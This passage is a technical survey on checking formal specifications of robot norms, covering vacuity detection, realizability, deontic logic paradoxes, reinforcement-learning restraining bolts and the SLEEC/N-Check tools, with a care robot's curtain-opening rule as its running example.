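*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that could be stronger and still hold. This helps explain why some alarms are harmless. A robot that opens the curtain every 20 minutes all day satisfies the second line of the table above, so *request* has no effect, but nothing is wrong with the rule. *Timed vacuity* applies the same idea to time limits. If a robot always opens the curtain within 5 minutes, the 30-minute limit could be tighter. That might only mean that the robot is quick, but if the limit turned out to be 30 hours, someone should check whether the unit is wrong.

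*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, warns that engineers may wait a long time for vacuity results that do not interest them. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Temporal antecedent failure*, proposes looking only for preconditions that the model never fulfils, including ones that unfold over time. It reports that in practice these always indicate a problem. The warning seems to conflict less with the IBM group's "always" than it first appears, because Purandare and Somenzi note that the original IBM algorithm handled only a restricted set of properties. Later definitions find more idle parts, and more of them turn out not to matter.

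One way to keep the broader test is to rank its alarms. *A framework for ranking vacuity results* (Ben-David and Kupferman, 2013) ranks them by how likely the altered formula is to hold by chance. Suppose that each symbol in the curtain rule were true or false at random every minute. "No dressed user ever asks" would almost certainly fail within an hour, so a model that satisfies it needs an explanation. "The curtain opens within 30 minutes whenever the user is dressed" would probably hold all day, so an alarm based on it deserves less attention. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for a commercial program verifier, recommends starting with the basic checks because the advanced ones flag some correct rules.

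### Vacuity without a model

All of these tests need a model of the robot, but people writing a norm may want to check it before anyone has designed the robot. *A framework for inherent vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2009) defines a version of vacuity that needs only the specification. A specification is inherently vacuous if someone can change it into a simpler, equivalent one. The paper shows that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when it is vacuous in every system that satisfies it, and that detecting inherent vacuity is no harder than other simple checks on a specification.

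Let Φ be the whole set of rules and φ one rule in it. The algorithm replaces one symbol in φ with the value that makes φ hardest to satisfy, producing φ′, and then checks whether Φ together with ¬φ′ is satisfiable. If it is not, every trace that satisfies the rules also satisfies φ′, so the symbol has no effect.

In the curtain example, let Φ be the correct pair of formulas plus the 40-minute ban. Replacing *open* with *false* in the first formula turns it into "no dressed user ever asks". The negation of this is "at some point a dressed user asks", so the program looks for a trace that satisfies all three rules and includes such a request. The deadline falls before the ban ends, so no such trace exists and the rules are inherently vacuous. The program can also report the simpler equivalent, that the rules allow only worlds in which no dressed user ever asks for the curtain, which would alarm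 any author. Tools for SLEEC rules look for related faults, which they divide into vacuous and situational conflicts.

The formula passes the test with the missing button, however, because nothing in it implies that the button does not exist. If the engineer adds `G ¬curtain_button` as a known fact about the robot, the same test finds the fault.

### Checking timed formulas that people wrote

Dokhanchi and colleagues combined these ideas into a debugger for requirements with time limits. It runs three checks in order and stops at the first failure:

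1. Validity. It tests the formula and its negation, and rejects the formula if no trace or every trace satisfies it.
2. Redundancy. If the formula joins several conditions with "and", it removes each one in turn and tests whether the others already imply it.
3. Vacuity. It replaces each occurrence of a symbol with its hardest value, as above, and tests whether the original formula implies the new one.

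The debugger first needs information about how the symbols relate to each other. If *a* stands for "speed over 100" and *b* for "speed over 80", a solver given only the two letters will consider impossible traces in which *a* is true and *b* is false. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split the conditions into ones that cannot overlap, such as "over 100" and "between 80 and 100". Norms have the same problem. The nursing-home rule depends on whether a user is "highly distressed", and if another rule mentions "distressed", somebody has to specify that the first implies the second.

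They tried the debugger on 87 formulas from an earlier study of VISPEC, a graphical tool in which people draw a requirement and the software writes the formula. The participants were 20 people from Arizona State University with little or no experience with requirements and 10 people from industry who had some. Each received ten requirements about a car, written in ordinary English. The debugger rejected 19 of the 87 formulas (22%): 5 for validity, 9 for redundancy and 5 for vacuity. Because the requirements were about speeds and engines and the participants used a drawing tool, this figure is not an estimate of the fault rate for legal or ethical norms.

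Comparing the participants' formulas with their tasks shows how much work an alarm leaves to the author. One task required that at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed would go over 100 within the next 10. A participant wrote:

`G≤40(v > 100) ∧ G≤40 F≤10(v > 100)`

The second half is the right formula. The first half is much stricter, since it requires the car to stay above 100 the whole time. Because the first half implies the second, the debugger reported the second as redundant. That is logically correct, but an author who deletes the redundant half is left with the wrong formula and gets no further warning.

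Something similar happened with the requirement to go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote `F≤30(v > 100) ∧ F≤20(v > 100)`, apparently using the 20 seconds as a second deadline. The debugger reported the first half as redundant. The remaining half requires only that the car go over 100 within 20 seconds, so a car that does so for an instant satisfies it. In both cases the alarm was useful because it showed that the author was confused, but the author still had to go back to the English requirement to find the error.

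Dokhanchi and colleagues say that the debugger finds only some of the logical faults in a specification. The 68 formulas that passed had none of the three faults it checks for, but they could still be incorrect translations.

The debugger handled many formulas in seconds, but one with only four occurrences of symbols took about 11 hours. Testing a formula without its time limits is sometimes a faster alternative. If a formula uses "eventually" but not "always", deleting the limits makes it easier to satisfy, so if the version without limits is unsatisfiable, the original is too. If it uses only "always", deleting the limits makes it harder to satisfy, so if the version without limits is satisfiable, the original is too. In eight examples, the test without limits ran between 36 and 333 times faster.

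The debugger also checks individual test traces. Even when a formula is sound, a test of it is worthless if the trigger never occurred or occurred only outside the time window that the rule covers. The debugger reports such traces separately, so that a thousand afternoons in the nursing home when nothing triggered the curtain rule are not counted as a thousand successful tests of it.

### Realizability

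A rule is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it, even if that trace depends on the user cooperating. A rule is realizable if the robot has a strategy that never breaks it, whatever the user does. The strategy can base each action on everything that has happened so far. An algorithm can decide whether such a strategy exists by solving the same kind of game as for a shield. For LTL in general, this can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so engineers often use simpler forms of specification that they can check efficiently.

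The curtain rules with the 40-minute ban are satisfiable, because the robot can follow them all if nobody ever asks. But they are not realizable, because the user decides whether to ask, and a single request while she is dressed forces the robot to break one rule or the other.

The check can also find a problem in the pair of formulas the authors presumably wanted. If the robot can open the curtain at the moment of the request, the pair is realizable, because the robot can act before anything changes. But if the motor needs two minutes, and the user undresses a minute after asking and stays undressed, the robot must either miss the deadline or break the prohibition. Software can find this sequence of events, but only the authors can decide what the robot should do in it. They might pause the countdown while the user is undressed, or cancel the duty altogether.

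Engineers can also assume the problem away. Let A be the assumption that a dressed user who asks stays dressed for the next half hour:

`G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → G≤30 ¬underdressed)`

The engineer now checks A → R, where R is the pair of rules. The formula means "if the assumption holds, the robot keeps the rules", and it is realizable even with the slow motor. However, it is also true whenever A is false, so it no longer requires the robot to keep the rules once a user breaks the assumption. Real users do break it, because people undress when they want to.

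A strong enough assumption makes any rules realizable. If we assume `G ¬request` ("nobody ever asks") and add the 40-minute ban to R again, a robot that never moves satisfies the specification. If nobody asks, the robot breaks no rule, and if somebody does ask, the assumption is false, so the implication is true. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe the same effect in model checking, where an environment that never sends a request makes the rule true of any system. Testing the assumption and the rules together for inherent vacuity exposes this case, because no trace that satisfies both includes a request.

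Another risk is that the robot can make an assumption false by its own actions. The care robot also helps people get dressed and, presumably, undressed. Under assumption A, when the user asks it to open the curtain, it could escape that duty by taking off her cardigan, if that leaves her underdressed. An algorithm that computes a controller from the formula may produce one that does this, unless another rule forbids it. Engineers can check for such loopholes by testing whether any controller can make the assumption false.

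### The four faulty curtain rules under each check

The table shows the results of the checks on the four faulty versions. It assumes that the curtain can open at once and that the robot opens it only when a rule requires it. It also assumes that both dressed and undressed users ask, always by voice.

| Faulty version | Satisfiable? | Can any trace break it? | Inherently vacuous? | Vacuous in the robot's model? | Realizable? |
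|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trigger is a button that nobody installed | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** | Yes |
| 2. A second rule bans opening for 40 minutes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | The robot breaks a rule | **No** |
| 3. Nothing forbids opening while the user is underdressed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4. The condition is reversed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The plain satisfiability test and the test for rules that are always true find none of the four faults. The checker can detect the missing button only if it has an accurate model of the robot. If the engineer who wrote the rule also wrote the model and put the button in both, the rule still passes. The 40-minute ban is the easiest fault to find because the rules contradict each other, which the checker can detect without outside knowledge.

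Versions 3 and 4 pass every check. If the robot had instead opened the curtain for everyone who asked, the model check would have reported that *underdressed* had no effect in either version. But that warning would depend on the robot's behavior, and the check would give no warning for a robot that followed version 4 exactly.

No check of the formula alone, however sophisticated, could show that version 4 is wrong. Version 4 differs from the correct first formula only in the missing ¬ in front of *underdressed*. If we reverse the truth value of *underdressed* throughout any trace, the new trace satisfies version 4 exactly when the original satisfies the correct formula. A check that treats *underdressed* as a mere symbol sees the same structure in both formulas, so if it rejects version 4, it must also reject the correct formula.

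To tell them apart, the program needs a fact about what the authors want. One scenario with a verdict would be enough, such as that the curtain must stay shut when an undressed user asks to have it opened.

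## What rules leave unsaid: underspecification and deontic formulas

Version 3 of the curtain rule passed every automatic check because its one formula is correct. But it lacks the second formula, which keeps the curtain shut while the user is underdressed. The rules are therefore underspecified, meaning they allow traces outside N, the set of traces the authors would accept.

A program can't detect underspecification from the rules alone. Suppose two care homes both use only the formula `G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)`. In one, the bedrooms face a busy street, and the staff would be horrified if the robot opened a curtain on an underdressed resident. In the other, the bedrooms overlook an empty walled garden, and the staff wouldn't mind. The formula is underspecified for the first home but not for the second. A program given only the formula has the same input in both cases, so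 it must give the same answer, which will be wrong for one of the homes.

Looking for rules that allow a lot doesn't help either, because good rules also allow a lot. The curtain rule leaves open whether the robot acts after 3 minutes or 12. It also leaves open whether the robot hums while it works, which nobody wants the rule to specify.

### An exception that forbids nothing

If "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A", as Troquard and colleagues argue, it is equivalent to "A or B". The order of an "or" makes no difference, so "the robot opens the curtain unless the user is undressed" has the same logical content as "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtain". They admit that this looks surprising. They define the longer phrase "A unless B, in which case C" as:

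`(¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)`

A bare "unless" is the special case in which C is always true. Version 3 therefore means "open the curtain unless the user is underdressed, in which case the robot may do anything", so a robot that opens the curtain just as the user steps out of the shower still obeys the rule.

Filling in the "in which case" closes only part of the gap. Troquard and colleagues' translation of the full nursing-home rule is:

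`(a ∧ ¬¬d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)`

Here *a* means that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The letters *o*, *n* and *s* stand for the robot's obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to explain itself. All three parts require *a*, so a robot that opens the curtains on a timer at seven in the morning triggers none of them and may expose a resident who has asked for nothing. The separate prohibition `G(underdressed → ¬open)` covers this case because its trigger doesn't mention a request.

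### Ways of looking for gaps

The most direct remedy is to list what could go wrong. Each item is a concern, a formula describing behaviour that should never happen, such as `F(underdressed ∧ open)`. A program tests whether the rules and the concern are satisfiable together. With version 3 they are, and the program can print a trace that follows the rules and still contains the behaviour. Feng and colleagues built such a check for SLEEC rules and call it an insufficiency check. It finds only harms that somebody has thought of. An author who had thought of the underdressed user would probably have written the prohibition, so the list is more useful if people other than the author write it.

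A broad principle can take the place of the list. Hassan and Logrippo's *Requirements and compliance in legal systems* uses the example of Canada's privacy law, which requires organizations to use data only for its intended purpose. The paper breaks this principle into detailed rules: collect data for a purpose, restrict access to that purpose, and destroy the data afterwards. A program can then look for a case that obeys the detailed rules but breaks the principle. Somebody must first formalize the principle, and may get that wrong too. Their analyser also searches only cases up to a fixed size, so it may be unable to confirm that an organization always destroys its data.

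Mutation coverage, a method from hardware verification, needs no list of harms. It starts from a model of a robot that satisfies the rules. A program makes one small change to the model, called a mutation, and runs the model checker again. If a rule now fails, the rules cover that piece of behaviour. If they all still pass, no rule depends on it. (Vacuity checking does the reverse: it changes the formula and keeps the model.)

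Suppose the robot in the model keeps the curtain shut when the user is underdressed. The program changes the model so that the robot opens the curtain at one such moment, and version 3 still passes, so the engineer learns that no rule requires the robot to keep it shut. Version 3 also passes if the robot opens the curtain for a dressed user who hasn't asked. Someone has to decide which of these results matters. The program can only mutate what is in the model, so if the engineer left out the user's state of dress, it will never find the missing rule about underdressed users.

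A program can also search for situations that no rule covers. Hassan and Logrippo imagine a city that forbids parking on downtown streets and sets a fine for each street by name, but leaves out Murray Street. A program can find the omission if it has a list of all downtown streets. For the curtain, the facts *request* and *underdressed* give four combinations, and version 3 imposes a duty in only one of them, when a dressed user asks. The program would report the other three, although only the two with an underdressed user are a concern. With twenty such facts, there are over a million combinations. Hassan and Logrippo warn that this check is often hard to carry out, especially when the rules involve times or amounts of money.

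### Silence as permission

Whether a missing rule is a gap depends on what people take the absence of a rule to mean. Version 3 permits the robot to open the curtain on an underdressed user, but only in the weak sense that nothing forbids it. Strong permission requires a rule that grants it, usually as an exception to a prohibition, and by that standard the case is undecided. Legal systems use both defaults. Criminal law generally allows whatever it doesn't forbid, while public officials in many countries may do only what the law empowers them to do. If software prints "permitted" when it has only found no prohibition, a reviewer may think somebody considered the case and approved it.

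Someone translating a legal text into formulas can omit a prohibition that the text leaves implicit. In *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*, Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023) compared compliance-checking programs using a licence agreement whose Article 1 grants the licensee a licence to evaluate a product. They translated this grant into a general prohibition on evaluating the product, a permission for anyone who has the licence, and a statement that the permission overrides the prohibition. Readers infer the prohibition, which the article doesn't state, because otherwise nobody would need a licence. If a translator writes down only the permission, the formulas are consistent, but someone without a licence can evaluate the product without violating any of them.

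### Duties that arise from a violation

In deontic logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises when another duty is broken. The post on AIhub gives the example of drivers who must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, they should slow down to leave more space in front.

An exception can be worded in much the same way. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), you ought not to kill the dog Fido, but if Fido is attacking a child, you ought to kill him. The attack removes the original duty, so killing the dog is not a violation. In the driving example, the original duty stands, and the short gap remains a violation even after the driver slows down. A translator who turned the driving rule into an exception would get a consistent formula that lets drivers close the gap as often as they like,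 provided they then slow down.

Standard deontic logic handles such duties badly. The classic example is Roderick Chisholm's, from 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The usual translation is:

1. `O(go)`
2. `O(go → tell)`
3. `¬go → O(¬tell)`
4. `¬go`

The English story makes sense, but the four lines that formalise it are inconsistent. Lines 1 and 2 imply O(tell), lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell), and an axiom of standard deontic logic rules out contradictory duties, as both *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explain. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the formulas also imply, for example, that Jones ought to burn his neighbours'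 house down.

A translator can remove the contradiction by writing line 3 in the same form as line 2, `O(¬go → ¬tell)`. But this line already follows from `O(go)`, as does `O(¬go → tell)`, so the formulas no longer express Jones's duty to keep quiet if he doesn't go.

Temporal formulas have a related problem. Suppose that the care home adds a repair to its prohibition, so that a robot that opens the curtain on an underdressed user must close it at the next step:

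`G(underdressed → ¬open)`

`G((underdressed ∧ open) → X close)`

The trigger of the repair rule never occurs in a trace that satisfies the prohibition, so the test for inherent vacuity classifies the repair rule as idle. An author who deletes the rule for that reason removes the only instruction for a robot that has already violated the prohibition.

Testing such a rule requires a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full, with a secondary duty to order supplies if it is not. The paper tested a duty of this kind by forcing a software agent to make the wrong move and then checking whether the secondary duty held from there.

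### Conflicts and priorities

The licence agreement also contains a real conflict. Article 2 forbids the licensee to publish the results of the evaluation without the licensor's approval. Article 4 obliges a licensee who has a commission for an independent evaluation to publish the results. A licensee with a commission but no approval is therefore both obliged and forbidden to publish, which in standard deontic logic again implies every formula.

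Logics with priorities avoid this because one rule can override another. Robaldo and colleagues let Article 4 override Article 2, and they acknowledge that they added this priority themselves because the text arguably doesn't say which article prevails. In SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the priority is one line of the form `Art4a > Art2a`. Reversing it would be just as consistent, but the licensee would then have to keep the results private. Either way, the formulas give a definite answer, so a reviewer who reads only the formulas can't tell that the licence doesn't give one.

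### Governatori's privacy act

Logicians also disagree about whether LTL can represent norms like these at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not be suitable. His argument has five premises:

1. People can break a norm without creating a contradiction, and if they then make up for it as the law provides, the outcome still counts as legal, though less than ideal.
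2. A formalization has to include permissions, because they can determine which prohibitions are in force.
3. A prohibition on A applies at every moment, so in LTL it becomes `G ¬A`.
4. A is permitted if it isn't prohibited. In LTL, `¬G ¬A` is equivalent to `F A`, so "A is permitted" becomes "A eventually happens".
5. A course of action complies with the law if it makes all the formulas true.

His example is a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law. Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order. Section 2 makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected information before accessing it. Section 3 forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

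A company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of Section 1, but the company still broke Section 3 because it never had permission to collect personal information. Governatori presented this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed without hesitation. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" because only a court or a similar authority could settle the point.

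In his formulas, A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. He adds an operator, ⊗, for duties with a remedy. The formula `¬A ⊗ B` is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true of the company |
|---|---|---|
| `¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)` | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it makes up for the breach. | The company destroyed the information. |
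| `C → F A` | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted. | The company had no court order. |
| `G ¬A → G ¬D` | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. | The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false. |
| `F A → F D` | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. | The company collected both. |

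All four formulas are true, so by premise 5 the company complied with the act. This wrong result comes from the third formula, which is supposed to ban the collection of medical information. The company lifted that ban by illegally collecting personal information, because when "permitted" means "eventually happens", any prohibited act counts as permitted once it occurs.

### The replies

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reject premise 4. Permission to do something has nothing to do with whether anyone will do it, so they blame the translation and not LTL. They leave out permission altogether and describe the traces that break the law:

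`F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))`

One formula is true of a trace if, at some moment, there is no court order and someone either collects medical information or collects personal information without ever destroying it. This formula correctly classifies the company's conduct as a violation. Two more formulas describe full compliance and compliance after a remedy, and every trace satisfies exactly one of the three.

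Governatori had conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that he had shown only that one formalization fails, agreed that using F for permission was open to objection, and noted that standard deontic logic produces the same paradox. But he dismissed building a specification from the compliant traces. He argued that people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and that they would learn nothing from checking a system against a specification derived from its own traces.

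The complaint about checking doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the act and can test any company against them. The complaint about legal reasoning is stronger. Their formula for compliance after a remedy includes `G(¬C → ¬D)`, "no medical information without a court order", but Section 3 doesn't mention court orders. Someone inferred that, under this act, permission to collect personal information always comes from a court order. If parliament later allows collection with consent as well, the wording of Section 3 will stay the same but its formula will be wrong. A lawyer who compares the formula with Section 3 will also have to reconstruct that inference.

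Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni partly agree with each side in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation the way O does. Suppose φ meant "p is obligatory when q" and were true of exactly the traces that comply. Then ¬φ would mean that p is not obligatory when q, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so ¬φ would have to be true of every trace, including those that make φ true, which is a contradiction. But `G(q → p)` still describes the traces that comply, which is enough for many purposes.

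They also wrote a program that does the legal reasoning. The norms stay in defeasible deontic logic. The program goes through every combination of facts, uses a theorem prover to check whether each one breaks a duty, and writes an LTL formula that excludes those that do. Someone can run it again after an amendment, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of facts.

They tried it on a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market. In one set of norms, the permission to cut wood depended on the permission to pick it up, much like Section 3 of the privacy act. The resulting formula produced the right behaviour on their map, but it described cutting wood by its effect, as being at a tree and then at wood. On another map, it would also have stopped the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring spot where wood was already lying.

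### Gentle murder and the pacifist merchant

Contrary-to-duty obligations remained a problem for the program. A well-known example is "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. If a single formula for compliance rules out every breach of the main duty, the duty to be gentle has no effect. The formula can instead also accept traces in which someone breaks the main duty but fulfils the secondary one. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the main duty then usually has no effect. That suits the privacy act, where destroying the information is a defence, but in the murder example any number of killings would comply as long as they were gentle.

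In the game, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if he was in one, negotiate with the bandits by handing over his goods. Under the strict formula he could not leave home, because every route led through danger. Under the lenient formula his most profitable route went through both dangerous areas. These routes were chosen by hand because the shielding tool was still under development. Both formulas are consistent, but each loses one of the two norms.

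Normative restraining bolts, the training method that punishes violations, keep both norms by dropping the single verdict. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give each norm its own temporal formula, which describes a violation, and its own penalty. In the follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the merchant's norms become:

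`F(danger)`

`F(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload)`

The software calculated penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. The game now pushed the merchant towards the market, and he negotiated in the one dangerous area he couldn't avoid and kept out of the other. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the method to learning with neural networks. These results show that temporal logic can help represent such duties, but the resulting behaviour also depends heavily on the penalties. Where norms conflict, the software derives the penalties from a priority order that the researchers supply, so an auditor has to check that order as well as the formulas.

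Time adds further difficulties. In Alechina and colleagues' formulas, each illegal collection must be followed by a destruction, but one destruction on Wednesday satisfies this requirement for collections on both Monday and Tuesday, even if the company keeps Monday's files. Alechina and colleagues also point out that a real law would set a time limit. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) extends a temporal logic to record which deadline and repair belong to each violation. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) criticizes deadline rules that someone can satisfy by an act from before the duty began. Other logicians combine deontic and temporal operators in one logic, and *Governing Governance* (2017) surveys several such combinations. This keeps "permitted" and "eventually" separate, but reviewers must then understand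 both kinds of operator.

### "Promptly" and "reasonable"

Some norms set no exact deadline. If the robot must open the curtain "promptly", two minutes is clearly acceptable and five hours clearly isn't, but people who know the rule well may disagree about 25 minutes. A formula with a deadline needs a number, so whoever writes `F≤30 open` has chosen a limit that the norm doesn't specify.

A formula that states only a numeric deadline can be wrong even when the number comes from the law. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to report a breach of personal data "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after they learn of it. An engineer might write this as `G(aware → F≤72h report)`. The formula allows a company that could report after two hours to wait three days, which probably breaks the law. It also counts a later report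 as a violation even if the company couldn't feasibly have met the deadline and may have done nothing wrong.

Replacing a vague term with a number is legitimate when the person doing it has the authority. A care home that writes its own rules can decide that "promptly" means 30 minutes. A company can also set itself a stricter limit than the law requires, because it bears the consequences. But a strict limit can harm other people when it is imposed on them. If a benefits office turns "a reasonable time to reply" into 14 days and stops payments on day 15, a claimant who was in hospital loses money because of a limit that no legislature set.

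"Reasonable" is harder to replace than "promptly" because it depends on more of the circumstances. Half an hour may be a reasonable wait on a mild afternoon but far too long when the sun is overheating the room and the user wants the curtain moved. Engineers can add conditions, but legislators often use such words because they can't list all the conditions in advance. Engineers could instead set two limits and have a person judge the cases between them. For example, the software could accept any wait under 10 minutes, report any wait over an hour as a violation, and refer the rest to a nurse.

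Anyone who puts a number in a formula should record who chose it and why, because ≤30 looks the same whether the ethicists agreed on it or a programmer guessed it.

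## Case studies: checking rule sets written by ethicists, lawyers and engineers

The curtain rules are few enough to check by hand, but a robot in daily use may need dozens of rules, many with exceptions, written by people from several professions. Feng and colleagues developed N-Check, a method for checking such rule sets, and built it into a program called LEGOS-SLEEC. They tried it on 233 rules that ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written for nine systems. The rule writers then reviewed the program's findings and decided which mattered.

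### The SLEEC language

All of these rules are in SLEEC, which resembles English so that a lawyer can read and write it. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) set out the full grammar in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*. A specification begins with definitions. An event is something that happens at an instant, such as a request, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure is a value that the robot can read whenever it needs to, such as the temperature or whether the user is dressed. The rules come next, and each one starts from an event. One example concerns a firefighting drone with a camera:

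`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless someone is nearby, in which case it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm next to a person is antisocial. A second "unless" removes both requirements above 35°C, because a fire nearby outweighs a bystander's privacy. A reader could easily take this second "unless" as an exception only to flying home, and conclude that a drone with nobody nearby must still sound its alarm in the heat. The language's definition rules this out, since a later "unless" overrides everything before it.

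Authors can also add a fallback with "otherwise", as in `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome`. A drone that never sounds its alarm but always flies home fully complies with this rule, much like the gentle murderer under the lenient formula.

If a rule has no time limit, its meaning depends on the software. Yaman and colleagues' version of `when CameraStart then SoundAlarm` doesn't limit how long the drone can take to sound the alarm. N-Check treats a missing limit as zero, so the alarm has to sound at the moment the camera starts. Someone reading the rule as English would probably expect a limit somewhere in between.

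Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP, a process notation in which a special event, "tock", marks each unit of time. Their tool, SLEECVAL, checks two rules at a time for conflicts and redundancies. AutoCheck, another tool from 2023 and the predecessor of N-Check, uses a satisfiability solver and reports the causes of the problems it finds, but it misses conflicts that arise only in particular situations.

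### Five faults in a rule set

Feng and colleagues explain several of their checks with these rules:

- r5: `when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`
- r6: `when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed`
- r7: `when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes`
- r8: `when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes`

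A rule is *redundant* if removing it allows no new traces. Rule r5 is redundant in a set with r6 and r7. When a dressed user asks, r6 requires the robot to signal at once, and r7 requires it to open the curtain within 20 minutes of the signal, so a robot that follows both always meets r5's 30-minute limit. Comparing rules in pairs would miss this, because neither r6 nor r7 implies r5 on its own. Rule r5 would not be redundant if r7 allowed 40 minutes, or under the 2023 reading of r6, which would let the robot signal an hour late.

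A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if no trace that obeys the whole set triggers it. Rule r5 has one when the set also contains r8, the 40-minute ban. Rule r8 does not, because an underdressed user can still ask, and then only r8 applies.

Some vacuous conflicts are harmless. Because SLEEC rules start from events, "never open the curtain while the user is underdressed" is awkward to write. Under N-Check's definitions, it can be written as `when OpenCurtain and underDressed then not OpenCurtain`. The robot can obey this rule only by never opening the curtain on an underdressed user, as intended. But the trigger can then never occur, so the check would report a conflict.

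A *situational conflict* arises only after a particular sequence of events. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) give an example in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, a paper on a later version of the tool. The robot must not call the emergency services for ten minutes if someone is on the floor and does not agree to the call. It must call the emergency services within five minutes if the smoke alarm sounds. The robot can usually follow both rules, but it has to break one if the alarm sounds within five minutes of the fall.

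The other two faults depend on what the rule writers want. A rule set is *restrictive* if it makes some desired behaviour impossible. In Feng and colleagues' example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although its designers wanted it to stay for at least 30. A rule set is *insufficient* if it allows some unwanted behaviour, which the rule writers describe to the program as a concern.

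Four of these checks come down to asking whether a set of traces is empty:

| Fault | Traces that the solver looks for | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy of a rule | Obey all the other rules and break this one | There are none |
| Vacuous conflict of a rule | Obey all the rules and trigger this one | There are none |
| Restrictiveness | Obey all the rules and include the desired behaviour | There are none |
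| Insufficiency | Obey all the rules and include the unwanted behaviour | There is at least one |

Situational conflicts are harder to search for, because the program must find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues look for a moment when a rule comes into force but an unavoidable duty from another rule already blocks the robot's response for the whole time allowed. Every conflict the program finds this way is real, but it misses some, such as those in which the blocking duty arises later. A clean result therefore does not prove that a rule set has no situational conflicts.

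### What the user sees

The program translates the rules into a form of first-order logic in which every event is an object with a time. Rule r5 becomes, roughly, "for every request at time *t* from a dressed user, there is an opening between *t* and *t* + 30". The time limit is a number in an inequality, so the solver doesn't need an automaton to count the minutes.

When the solver finds a trace, the program shows it to the user. When no trace exists, the solver produces a step-by-step proof of this, and the program works back through the proof to find the words in the rules that it depended on. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First Order Logic with Relational Object* (2024) adds that such proofs are needed to check the solver's answers, because solvers are complex programs that make mistakes.

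For the redundant curtain rule, the screen shows r5, then the words "Because of the following SLEEC rules", then r7 and r6, with the redundant clauses highlighted. For a situational conflict, the screen also lists the events and measures that lead to it. The user reads SLEEC and short traces, and never sees the underlying logic.

### A privacy concern that seems to be reversed

To illustrate insufficiency, Feng and colleagues test r5 on its own against what they call a privacy concern. Their preprint prints it as:

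`exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed`

As written, the concern is that a dressed user asks for the curtain to be opened, which threatens nobody's privacy. The intended concern was presumably that the robot opens the curtain for an underdressed user. The sample diagnosis reports that the concern "is raised" and lists a request, an opening and `underDressed=False`. A few pages later the same formula appears as an example of desirable behaviour, which fits its literal meaning. Feng and colleagues don't comment on this, so the reversal is an inference from the printed examples and may only be a slip in preparing the text.

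This may be a mistake, but the formula is well formed and the verdict does not reveal it. Rule r5 requires nothing when the user is underdressed, so it is insufficient for the intended concern as well.

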